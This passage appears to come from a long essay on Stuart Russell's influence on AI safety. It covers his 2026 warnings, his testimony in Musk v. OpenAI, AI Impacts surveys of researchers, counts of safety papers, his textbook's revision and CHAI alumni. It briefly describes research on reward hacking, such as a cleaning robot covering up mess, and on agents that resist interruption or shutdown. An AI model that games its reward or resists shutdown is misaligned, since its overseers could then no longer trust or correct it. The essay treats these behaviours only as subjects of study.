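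His examples had also become more dramatic. At the center's launch he talked about a robot cleaning a bath with the wrong dress. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, also from November 2026, he suggested that machines might "turn off the sun for a few days" or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, to illustrate that people might not understand what a superior intelligence did to them. But a listener who doubts that such machines are possible will find this easier to dismiss than the bath example.

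### Why the companies keep going

By 2026 Russell was arguing less from his own theory than from what the companies' leaders said. Gilman describes a podcast conversation with him from the middle of that year in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*. Russell said that one chief executive, whom he would not name, did not expect governments to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster," and considered that the best case. The alternative was a larger, irreversible disaster. Asked what a Chernobyl-scale disaster could look like, Russell suggested an engineered pathogen, or hackers using AI to black out a whole country or stop its banks from working for weeks. He said Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars.

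Gilman concluded that "the industry's own leadership" had accepted that a disaster was needed. That is a lot to infer from one anonymous executive, quoted secondhand. Public statements by Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are better evidence. Both said that year that they would stop if everyone else agreed to stop.

Gilman describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows an example, with a company's payoff for each combination of choices.

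| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they paused. A promise to pause doesn't change this, because each company gains by breaking it. A government could change it with a penalty of more than 1 for racing.

But Amodei and Hassabis said they would stop if the others did. If they meant it, they must prefer pausing alongside a paused rival to racing ahead alone. Suppose the 3 in the table is a 5. Then a company does best by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races, so it needs confidence that the rival has stopped. Inspectors could provide that confidence, and no penalty would be needed. If both men were sincere, then, the problem is easier than the one Gilman names. But someone still has to organize the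 inspections, and a single company that preferred to race could spoil the agreement.

### Evidence for Musk

On 4 May 2026, Russell testified for Elon Musk in Oakland, California, in Musk's suit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its promise to remain a nonprofit. According to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026), Russell was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology.

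The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had barred discussion of existential threats, so the jury did not hear the argument for which Russell is best known. He instead described discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also told the court that whichever company built AGI first would gain a large and growing lead. His testimony helped explain why companies might neglect safety, but he was not there to assess OpenAI's documents or internal safety policies in detail. As eWeek noted, his testimony did not show that OpenAI had broken a particular commitment.

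On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury took less than two hours and that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Because the verdict was about a deadline, it does not show whether the jurors believed Russell.

Russell's work on the case may have weakened his standing as a neutral expert. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reports that he charged $5,000 an hour and earned roughly $250,000, about a fifth of his annual income. His client, Musk, also owned a competitor, xAI, which launched in the year Musk signed the pause letter, and the judge remarked on this to the lawyers. The money gave anyone who wanted to discount Russell's views a reason to do so, but there is little sign that it changed them, since he had been saying much the same for years without it.

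### What his standing was worth

Journalists almost always mention the textbook when they introduce Russell. Gilman cites it to distinguish him from "most people who make apocalyptic predictions," and Time points out that he spent the first half of his career advancing the technology he now warns about. *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026) describes him as a technology optimist who began issuing warnings. Russell was already asking in 1995 what would happen if AI succeeded, so the change is less dramatic than it sounds.

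His reputation can also lend weight to other people's claims. According to Hindustan Times, Russell said at the Delhi summit in November that company heads expected AGI between 2027 and 2030, and that as an outsider he did not know where the leading edge was. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, an account of the same conversation, presents the forecast as Russell's own, with AGI one to four years away. This attributes the same dates to a professor with nothing to sell instead of to executives who are raising money.

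Russell's textbook gives him authority, but it also taught a generation of students the approach he now considers mistaken. When ERR asked whether he regretted not building safety and ethics into it by 2010, Russell added "or even in 1994." He said that the first edition had given examples of badly chosen objectives, but that he had not noticed the general mistake, which he now calls the standard model.

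All this supports the claim that Russell made the concern respectable enough for editors, broadcasters and senators to give it a hearing. It doesn't show that he changed the minds of people who knew the subject. Geoffrey Hinton, perhaps the best-known researcher to change his mind, said in 2023 that he did so because of what language models could do. Some readers were unmoved by Russell's credentials, including a commenter under Gilman's article who claimed thirty years in the technology industry and compared belief in AGI to a religious mania.

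Even a researcher's statement that Russell changed their mind would be weak evidence of his influence. People often misremember why they changed their minds, and those he didn't persuade have little reason to write about it. After 2022, almost anyone who had read his book had also used ChatGPT, which could have changed their mind instead. A statement would be stronger evidence if it came before then and named a particular argument. Bengio's remark in the 2019 thread with LeCun that he liked Russell's use of uncertainty meets both conditions, but Bengio did not say that the idea had changed his mind.

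Russell's own best example of a change among officials suggests that events caused it. He told Gilman that the White House had begun talking to the major laboratories about a regime like the Food and Drug Administration's, which requires evidence that a drug is safe before anyone may sell it. Six months earlier, he said, such a conversation would have been unthinkable. In those six months, Anthropic's model Fable 5 had shown alarming skill at cyberattacks in testing, and the Commerce Department had ordered the company to suspend it three days after release. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

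## What surveys of AI researchers show about Russell's argument

Russell addressed senators and radio audiences, but he most wanted to change his own profession. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it showed some respondents a summary of Russell's 2014 comment on Edge and asked what they thought of the argument. Their answers are the most direct evidence of how AI researchers received his version of the problem.

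### The questions and the answers

Respondents read that a highly advanced system will give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want." As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they then answered three questions:

1. Does this argument point at an important problem?
2. How valuable is it to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI?
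3. How hard is the problem, compared with other problems in AI?

Each question had five possible answers. For importance, they ran from "not a real problem" to "among the most important problems in the field."

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. It kept the questions almost unchanged, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the answers are fairly comparable.

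A fourth survey followed in December 2024, and its results were published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The last column below comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the survey on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It is unclear from the article whether AI Impacts asked about Russell's argument again.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
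|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Conferences and journals sampled | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Russell's problem is "very important" or "among the most important" | Lower | Similar | 54% | |
| Russell's problem is "harder" or "much harder" than others | Lower | Similar | 57% | |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% | |
| Median chance that AI causes human extinction or something as bad | | 5% | 5% | 10% |
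| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

The 54% for 2023 combines 41% who chose "very important" and 13% who chose "among the most important." The 57% combines 36% who chose "harder" and 21% who chose "much harder." On the third question, respondents did not in general think that working on the problem today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2022 and report lower ratings on all three questions in 2016. Their main text gives percentages only for 2023, so the table uses words for the earlier years.

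Far fewer than 2,778 people answered these three questions, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving each person a random selection. In a preprint with the same title, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) don't state how many people answered each one, though they link to a file of response counts. With fewer than about 600 answers, a result of 54% would be within sampling error of an even split, so it wouldn't establish a majority. Only about 200 answers would be enough to put the 57% result above half.

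### When opinion changed

The same difficulty affects the rise since 2016, for which Grace and colleagues report no significance test in their main text. But they give full numbers for a related question, whether society should give AI safety research more priority. They defined AI safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, which is broader than Russell's problem and includes, for example, policy research.

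In 2016, 49% of 167 respondents wanted more priority for it. In 2022, 68% of 263 did. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.49 \times 0.51}{167} + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{263}} \approx 0.048,$$

so the rise of 19 points has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points either way, and chance is a poor explanation for it. The further rise to 70% of 1,329 respondents in 2023 is only 2 points, with a margin of about 6, and could easily be chance. If similar numbers of people answered the Russell questions, the share calling his problem very important would have had to rise by about 10 points between 2016 and 2022 to exceed sampling error.

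The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. ChatGPT therefore can't explain most of the increase in researchers' support for safety research after 2016. The increase coincided with the center's first six years and the publication of *Human Compatible*, but also with rapid progress in AI, and the survey doesn't separate the effects of these influences.

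After ChatGPT's release, researchers seem to have come to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more worried about it. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer. The average probability they gave that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or something as bad was 20.5% in 2022 (162 respondents) and 19.4% in 2023 (661 respondents), a difference within the margin of error of about 4.5 points. On a more general question about the long-run effects of such machines, the share who put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48% to 38%, which is more than sampling error would explain.

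In all three surveys, AI Impacts also asked about the intelligence explosion, the part of MIRI's case that Russell had dropped. Researchers rated how likely it was that AI systems doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was "even chance" every time. Researchers apparently warmed to Russell's argument during this period but not to the intelligence explosion, which fits the idea that his version was easier for them to accept. This evidence is only suggestive, because "even chance" covered everything from 41% to 60%, and the median could stay in that range even if many people changed their minds.

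The rise also doesn't prove that any individual changed their mind. AI Impacts drew a new sample each time, from a field that was growing fast. If newcomers took the problem more seriously than researchers already in the field, the average would rise even if nobody reconsidered. The preprint's list of participants who agreed to be named includes Bart Selman, one of the center's founding investigators, and several researchers who specialize in AI safety. As more such researchers publish at the main conferences, more of them enter the sample.

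Finding out whether researchers changed their minds or were replaced by others with different views would require questioning the same people twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that did this for forecasts by returning to people who had answered in 2016. Its newly contacted respondents were fairly optimistic, giving a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in each of the three AI Impacts surveys that asked. This is weak evidence because the organizers and samples differed, but it doesn't suggest that concern had grown by 2019, when the center was three years old.

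### Important, but not a better use of time

Many researchers agreed that Russell's problem was important and hard but did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems. A LessWrong post, *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, called it "crazy" not to rank the problem among the most important in the field. A commenter replied that a problem is important when "you have a reasonable attack" on it, regardless of the problem's consequences.

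The commenter's point can reconcile the three answers. Suppose that aligning advanced AI matters three times as much as making image recognition more reliable, but that a year's work on it makes only a tenth as much progress. A year spent on alignment is then worth $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ times as much as a year spent on image recognition. *Expert Survey* (2025) similarly asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, then multiplied the two ratings. A respondent could also accept the problem but think it can wait, because the 2023 sample expected machines that outperform people at everything to be about 24 years away.

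Russell had hoped that alignment would become an ordinary part of AI, but he had persuaded fewer people on this question. A professor who rates the problem "very important" but no more valuable to work on than her current project has no reason to switch.

Respondents were also less concerned about this problem than about several others. In 2023, 1,345 people rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, and 86% thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When the scenarios were ordered from most to least extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals were "not set right" came seventh, and systems with the wrong goals gradually reducing the human role in decisions came tenth. The ratings don't show whether respondents thought these two scenarios were less likely than the others or less harmful.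 Even so, more than 30% thought each of the two deserved at least substantial concern.

In the same year, 55% of 671 respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Some respondents may have been thinking of the general public's concerns. The result still suggests that researchers could find Russell's argument respectable while dismissing much of what they heard about AI risk elsewhere.

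### Who answered

Of the researchers AI Impacts invited, 17% responded in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the fourth survey. If those who already worried about AI were more likely to respond, the results would overstate researchers' concern.

It would not take much to remove the majority. Suppose that researchers who thought Russell's problem very important were 1.5 times as likely to respond as those who did not. The 54% among respondents would then correspond to

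$$\frac{54/1.5}{54/1.5 + 46} \approx 44\%$$

of everyone invited. Differences of this size did occur between other groups. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who had and had not replied, and found that industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely.

Opinions about risk are less likely to have made such a difference. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, and the $50 that AI Impacts offered for a survey of about 16 minutes should have attracted people with no special interest in the subject. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Very few of those who started the survey skipped questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys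 may have the opposite bias and include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

The bias could help explain the change since 2016 only if it grew over that period. It may have grown, because AI Impacts became better known and its invitations linked to earlier surveys. The added conferences are a smaller concern because they were included only after the main rise, and in 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences held views very similar to those of the other respondents.

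Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund jointly funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Open Philanthropy also funded the center, which adds to the overlap among funders and researchers in the field. But Grace and colleagues preregistered their 2023 analysis and published the anonymized answers, so skeptics can check their figures.

### Russell's name and the wording

The questions may also have raised agreement by presenting an argument first. Respondents read one side, with no reply from someone like LeCun, and then judged it within a few minutes. Russell's name may have raised agreement further, since many of them had presumably learned AI from his textbook. AI Impacts could have measured the effect of his name by showing half the respondents the same argument without attribution. It ran similar tests on other questions in 2023 and found, for example, that adding research on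 bias to its examples of AI safety research made no detectable difference to the answers.

Wording can also affect the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction from a loss of control, and they gave an average probability of 19.4%. Others, asked about extinction from AI advances of any kind, gave 16.2%. The difference exceeds sampling error, yet the first possibility is part of the second and cannot be more likely. Describing how a catastrophe would come about apparently made it seem more probable. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts stresses that the median was at least 5% on all four questions about such outcomes. That supports the general finding that researchers take the risk seriously, but the survey question about Russell's problem was asked in only one wording.

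AI Impacts used nearly the same questions each time, so a constant effect of wording would not explain a rise. But the effect of Russell's name may have changed, because he was much better known outside his field in 2022 than in 2016. Some of the increase could reflect his greater fame.

### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

Portfolio reports that the median probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe doubled in the fourth survey, from 5% to 10%. The average rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The margin of error on that 2.1-point increase is about 2 points, if about half of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions received this version and their answers were as spread out as in 2023. Medians can jump because people tend to answer in round numbers. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these conferences.

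Other recent surveys used different respondents and less direct questions about alignment. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about the main danger of the next ten years. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% chose malicious use, 28.2% chose economic and political effects, and a smaller share chose alignment. The poll is small, with a margin of error of about 9 points on the first figure, but its ranking resembles the one from 2023.

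A larger study, by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, gathered judgments from 272 specialists in AI risk across 37 countries. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they expected the most severe harms from AI with dangerous capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, competition, concentrated power, and false information. It lists misalignment as one of several ways dangerous capabilities could do harm. Because the participants specialize in AI risk, their answers can't show what the rest of the field thinks.

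For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. That risk is closer to MIRI's old concern with self-improving machines than to Russell's household robots. The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

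*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. So some who told AI Impacts that Russell's problem was very important may have been reading his argument for the first time.

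## Publications, textbooks, careers and the other causes of the change

Publications are better evidence than surveys of how researchers spend their time, because a researcher can call a problem important in a survey and never work on it. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) reports a marked rise in AI safety papers from 2015, the year before CHAI opened.

### Counting the papers

Juric and colleagues searched for eleven topics, including value alignment, fairness, privacy and AI policy. They adjusted their queries in Scopus, a database of academic publications, until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic. Then they ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar and kept papers from 1985 to 2019.

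Research on explaining what AI systems do contributed most to the growth. Value alignment research was also growing strongly, but from a much lower level. Interruptibility (whether people can stop a system) and reward hacking (when a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend) attracted less attention than other topics.

Most of the papers had little to do with Russell's argument. The keyword "machine learning" appeared on 3,052 papers, and "fuzzy systems," an older method for reasoning with vague categories, appeared on 929. An engineer who explained why a program rejected a loan application could count as a safety researcher without having heard of Russell. Juric and colleagues also didn't divide their count by the total output of AI research, which was growing quickly. They listed the increase in publishing outlets among their possible biases.

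A narrower search found a similar starting date. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that researchers began publishing on value alignment "in earnest around 2015." That date may partly reflect when the term came into use, since Russell and MIRI began using "alignment" in late 2014. A search for the term will miss earlier work under other names, such as Ng and Russell's 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning.

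*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growth in AI safety papers since 2016. It assumes, reasonably but without testing, that the spread of deep learning caused part of that growth.

CHAI opened at the end of August 2016, and a conference paper usually takes months to write and review, so the center cannot have started the rise and can have had little effect on anything published before 2017. Russell himself could have helped start it, since his Edge comment appeared in November 2014 and his research agenda circulated in draft from January 2015.

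In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel (2020) tried to count papers by motive. They excluded papers that their authors would probably have written even without worrying about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with very large effects on society. That left 92 technical papers for 2019, 73 of them from 17 organizations with a declared interest in safety. Riedel and Deibel named CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the largest contributors. MIRI was one of the 17 organizations, but they did not name it in that group.

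The figures for 2020 were lower, at 82 papers, 50 of them from the 17 organizations. Riedel and Deibel had no convincing explanation for the drop. They had asked the organizations for lists of publications, which probably exaggerates the organizations' share. In the comments under *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, one of the two conceded that unaffiliated researchers were hard to track. Still, CHAI was evidently a leading producer of a very small literature.

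### The growth after 2020

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covers the years since then. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, seven on machine learning and language processing and three on ethics. Safety was the main focus of 34 papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, and the steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024. The conferences also grew. Had safety kept its 2020 share, the number of safety papers in 2025 would have been

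$$20{,}160 \times \frac{34}{6{,}946} \approx 99.$$

The other 1,183 reflect a rise in safety's share of accepted papers from 0.5% to 6.4%.

Silva defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems." Few researchers had such systems to study in 2020, so the definition may miss earlier work on the same problem. A paper about a small robot learning its owner's preferences could easily have been counted as general machine learning. The true increase is probably somewhat smaller than thirteenfold, but a change in wording is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

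The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, reports much larger figures. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. As the table shows, the totals depend heavily on what researchers count.

| Count | What qualifies | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
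| Riedel and Deibel | Technical work motivated by concern about transformative AI | 2019 | 92 |
| McKinlay and colleagues | Selected computer science papers on value alignment | To November 2023 | 172 |
| Silva | Papers at ten conferences with safety as their main focus | 2020 | 34 |
| Silva | The same | 2025 | 1,282 |
| ETO | English-language articles classified as AI safety | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

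In ETO's data, output of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States and 365% in China. CHAI tried to build connections with China, but growth this fast so far from Berkeley suggests a cause common to many countries, such as the spread of AI. American work was still cited more. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found American authors on 30% of safety articles and 44% of the most cited 10%.

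### Who publishes with whom

Russell wanted alignment to become an ordinary part of AI, but much of the research comes from a fairly separate community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same camp, safety or ethics. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two camps. When the 400 best-connected authors were removed, the share of links within one camp rose to 90.7%.

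The two camps also rarely discuss each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,536 papers on how much they engaged with the other field. It placed 95.4% in the category "disengagement," which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between safety and ethics. That description seems too strong for what they measured, since a paper about a robot's off switch can leave out bias in hiring software simply because it is about something else.

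Ethics and safety papers still differ in what they cover. In Silva's sample, 78% of ethics papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva attributes the dominance of AI safety partly to money and political influence, and argues that it draws attention away from harms people already suffer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Russell's International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as an example of bridging the divide.

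### Whom the papers cite

These studies give no simple ranking of Russell, CHAI and MIRI by citations. Riedel and Deibel did total the citations to each organization's work, dividing the credit equally when several organizations contributed to a paper. A paper with authors from CHAI, MIRI and DeepMind would give each a third of its citations, even if one had done nearly all the work. Riedel and Deibel warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper.

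Researchers apparently cite Berkeley's work for how to state the problem, but rely on company papers for how to train a system. McKinlay and colleagues call the 2016 assistance-game paper "influential" and suggest it is the likely source of the view, found in some later papers, that value alignment means coordinating the objective functions of people and machines. Smart and colleagues cite it for the assumption that a machine can learn people's values by watching what people do, but the four papers on human feedback that they treated as canonical, partly for their high citation counts, came from researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, not CHAI.

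CHAI (2022) claimed a wider role for its theory, reporting a formal proof that many settings studied by other safety groups fit within the assistance-game framework. That may be true, but it would not show that CHAI influenced those groups, who could have developed their settings without reading its work.

Accounts of the field's history also differ. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) called AI safety "nascent" and named Russell and Bostrom as its prominent supporters. They noted that it had no independent conference, though workshops on it had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. The field's test of a good system, which they adapted from Russell, is whether the designer has represented everything people might care about as something uncertain that the machine can learn. Gilbert worked at CHAI, however, so he was not an outside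 observer.

Roytburg and Miller instead trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credit a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere with turning the two men's concerns into a technical program. Their history omits Russell, although they wrote for his association and described its shared goal as "human-compatible AI." If they are right, the change began outside Berkeley.

### What else happened between 2014 and 2016

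Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Bostrom drew heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas and called the difficulty of getting human values into a machine the "value-loading problem." The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August. Russell praised it on the jacket. It probably brought more people to the subject than anything he had published by then, but it gave computer scientists little to work on. Russell dated his own change of mind to 2013, so the book can't explain it.

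The Future of Life Institute did more to bring researchers together. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico that included leading AI researchers as well as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It then released an open letter to accompany the research agenda Russell had helped write. Thousands signed, including Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the skeptical AAAI panel six years earlier. The letter mainly demanded that AI systems "must do what we want them to do." Hardly anyone in the field would argue against that, so the letter was easy to sign. Even so, some people saw the agenda as hostile to their work. Russell and his colleagues reported that critics had called it "anti-AI," a label the group rejected.

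Musk gave the institute $10 million that month. In July it awarded about $7 million, including a contribution from Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects chosen from roughly 300 applications. The average was

$$\frac{\$7{,}000{,}000}{37} \approx \$190{,}000.$$

In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round, Russell received a grant for research on value alignment, Michael Wellman received one for work on AI and the financial system, and MIRI received another. The round was larger than CHAI's five-year grant, came thirteen months earlier and funded dozens of research groups. It is a more plausible cause of the growth in academic work around 2016 than the center is. But Russell helped create the opportunity, because he co-wrote the agenda that described the kind of research the institute wanted.

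Musk also co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, although donors gave only a fraction of that. OpenAI hired researchers to work on safety and, with DeepMind, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback.

MIRI's concerns reached DeepMind directly, without going through Berkeley. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, and the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. One of them, Shane Legg, had worried about superhuman AI for years. He and Demis Hassabis had met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2010. In June 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published work on agents that do not learn to resist interruption. Armstrong had co-written the 2015 paper on the shutdown problem with researchers at MIRI.

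The 2016 paper that Roytburg and Miller credit was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," which appeared on 21 June, ten weeks before CHAI's launch. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it. They described five problems using a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because going around would take longer. (The paper calls this a negative side effect.)
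- Rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. (Reward hacking.)
- It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away. (Scalable oversight.)
- While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. (Safe exploration.)
- Habits it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. (Distributional shift.)

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Dario Amodei and his colleagues, suggested experiments for each problem and did not ask readers to believe in an intelligence explosion. Russell had taken a similar approach with his examples of household robots, but Amodei's group worked with the neural networks that most of the field was adopting, and several of them worked at the laboratories building those networks. The paper also discussed the assistance game as one possible way to avoid side effects, which is evidence that Russell's group influenced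 other researchers before the center existed. The paper is also a rival to the center as an explanation for the growth that followed.

Several of these events involved the same people. Musk recommended Bostrom's book, paid for the grants and helped start OpenAI. Four "Concrete Problems" authors advised Open Philanthropy in the year it funded CHAI. These causes are too closely connected for anyone to measure their separate contributions. Deep learning was also improving quickly throughout the period, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Such successes would have drawn attention to the risks of AI even if Russell had never written about them.

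### ChatGPT and the size of the field

Despite these events and the center, safety was still a small part of academic AI in 2020, when it was the focus of one in 200 accepted papers in Silva's sample. The steepest rise came within two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers need about that long to change projects, run experiments and get a paper through review.

There are practical reasons to think ChatGPT and its successors caused much of this rise. A student in 2018 who wanted to study a system that misunderstood people usually had to build a simulation first. By 2023, a student could find examples in an afternoon by using a chatbot that millions of people used. Companies were also hiring for the same skills, which made the subject a safer choice for a dissertation.

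The existing researchers still mattered, because a student who arrived in 2023 needed research problems, a supervisor and papers to read, and a small group can supply these to many newcomers. The textbook and the careers of the center's early members are therefore more informative than the paper counts, since they can show what was in place before the newcomers arrived.

### The textbook's fourth edition

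The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* came out in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig began by defining AI as the study of agents that act rationally. Their second chapter advised readers to choose a performance measure based on what they actually wanted, and warned that a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up could dump the dirt and pick it up again. They treated the faulty objective as a mistake in one design, and didn't discuss AI's risk to humanity until the next-to-last chapter.

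The first chapter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a new subsection called "Beneficial machines." In it, Russell and Norvig say that what they call the standard model is probably not the right one in the long run, because it assumes that people can give a machine a complete and correct objective. They then introduce the value alignment problem, so students can read about it before they reach neural networks. In the preface, they explain that they no longer assume the machine knows the objective.

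In later chapters, Russell and Norvig turn the idea into exercises. They cover the off-switch game with decision theory, and the assistance game, including the paperclip example, with other games. A student can therefore work out when a robot should defer to a person, just as she would work out a chess move. But most of the book's algorithms still take the objective as given, because researchers had not yet redesigned them to work without that assumption.

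In his 2026 interview with ERR, Russell explained that the 1994 edition had used the idea of an agent to connect subjects that researchers had treated separately. Each subject had its own measure of success, such as a short route, a won game or a cup lifted off a table. This framework fit nearly all AI research of the time, which helps explain why he did not notice that its common assumption would fail outside the laboratory. He also recalled that none of his teachers had mentioned ethics in any course during his doctorate.

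He told ERR that the 2020 edition already described how to train the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, and included text generated by OpenAI's GPT-2. At the time, nobody expected such text to be true. The edition did not cover the later training that makes models helpful or teaches them to reason. It therefore introduced students to value alignment early, without covering the systems on which most of them would later study it.

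The textbook's new first chapter is the piece of evidence hardest to attribute to other causes, because Russell wrote the book and changed it to match his own theory. By itself, the chapter shows only that he changed his mind. The book's wide use doesn't show that others agreed, since more than a thousand universities had adopted earlier editions for other reasons and instructors can skip a subsection. But the revision did make value alignment part of the standard introduction to the field, which neither Bostrom nor MIRI was in a position to do.

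### Where the early students and staff went

The center's people also took the subject to other institutions. The table follows seven of them.

| Person | At CHAI | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctoral student | Professor at MIT, where he started the Algorithmic Alignment Group |
| Jaime Fisac | Doctoral student | Professor at Princeton, where he started the Safe Robotics Lab |
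| Rohin Shah | Doctoral student | Safety researcher and team leader at Google DeepMind |
| Anca Dragan | Founding investigator | Head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind from 2024 |
| Smitha Milli | Student | Research scientist at Meta |
| Adam Gleave | Doctoral student | Co-founder and head of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group |
| Rosie Campbell | Assistant director | OpenAI, then Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies AI welfare |

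Hadfield-Menell and Fisac are the clearest cases of academic influence, because both are professors and their students may become professors themselves. In 2023, Hadfield-Menell's student Stephen Casper led a widely cited survey of the weaknesses of reinforcement learning from human feedback. McKinlay and colleagues discuss Fisac's definition of value alignment. But both men began their doctorates at Berkeley before CHAI existed, and Dragan was already a professor there, so CHAI didn't recruit them to Berkeley, though it may have given them time and colleagues.

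Shah's case is better evidence of the center's influence. He was a doctoral student working on program synthesis, or getting computers to write programs, before he moved to CHAI in 2017. The center let him make that change without leaving academic computer science. He had been active in effective altruism, though, so he may already have had the motive and only needed a position. In 2018 he started the newsletter that helped spread the term "AI alignment."

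Milli later tested how social media algorithms affect what people see and whether they are glad to have seen it. This work is close to Russell's complaint that companies maximize clicks instead of what users want, although many people outside CHAI were studying the same platforms.

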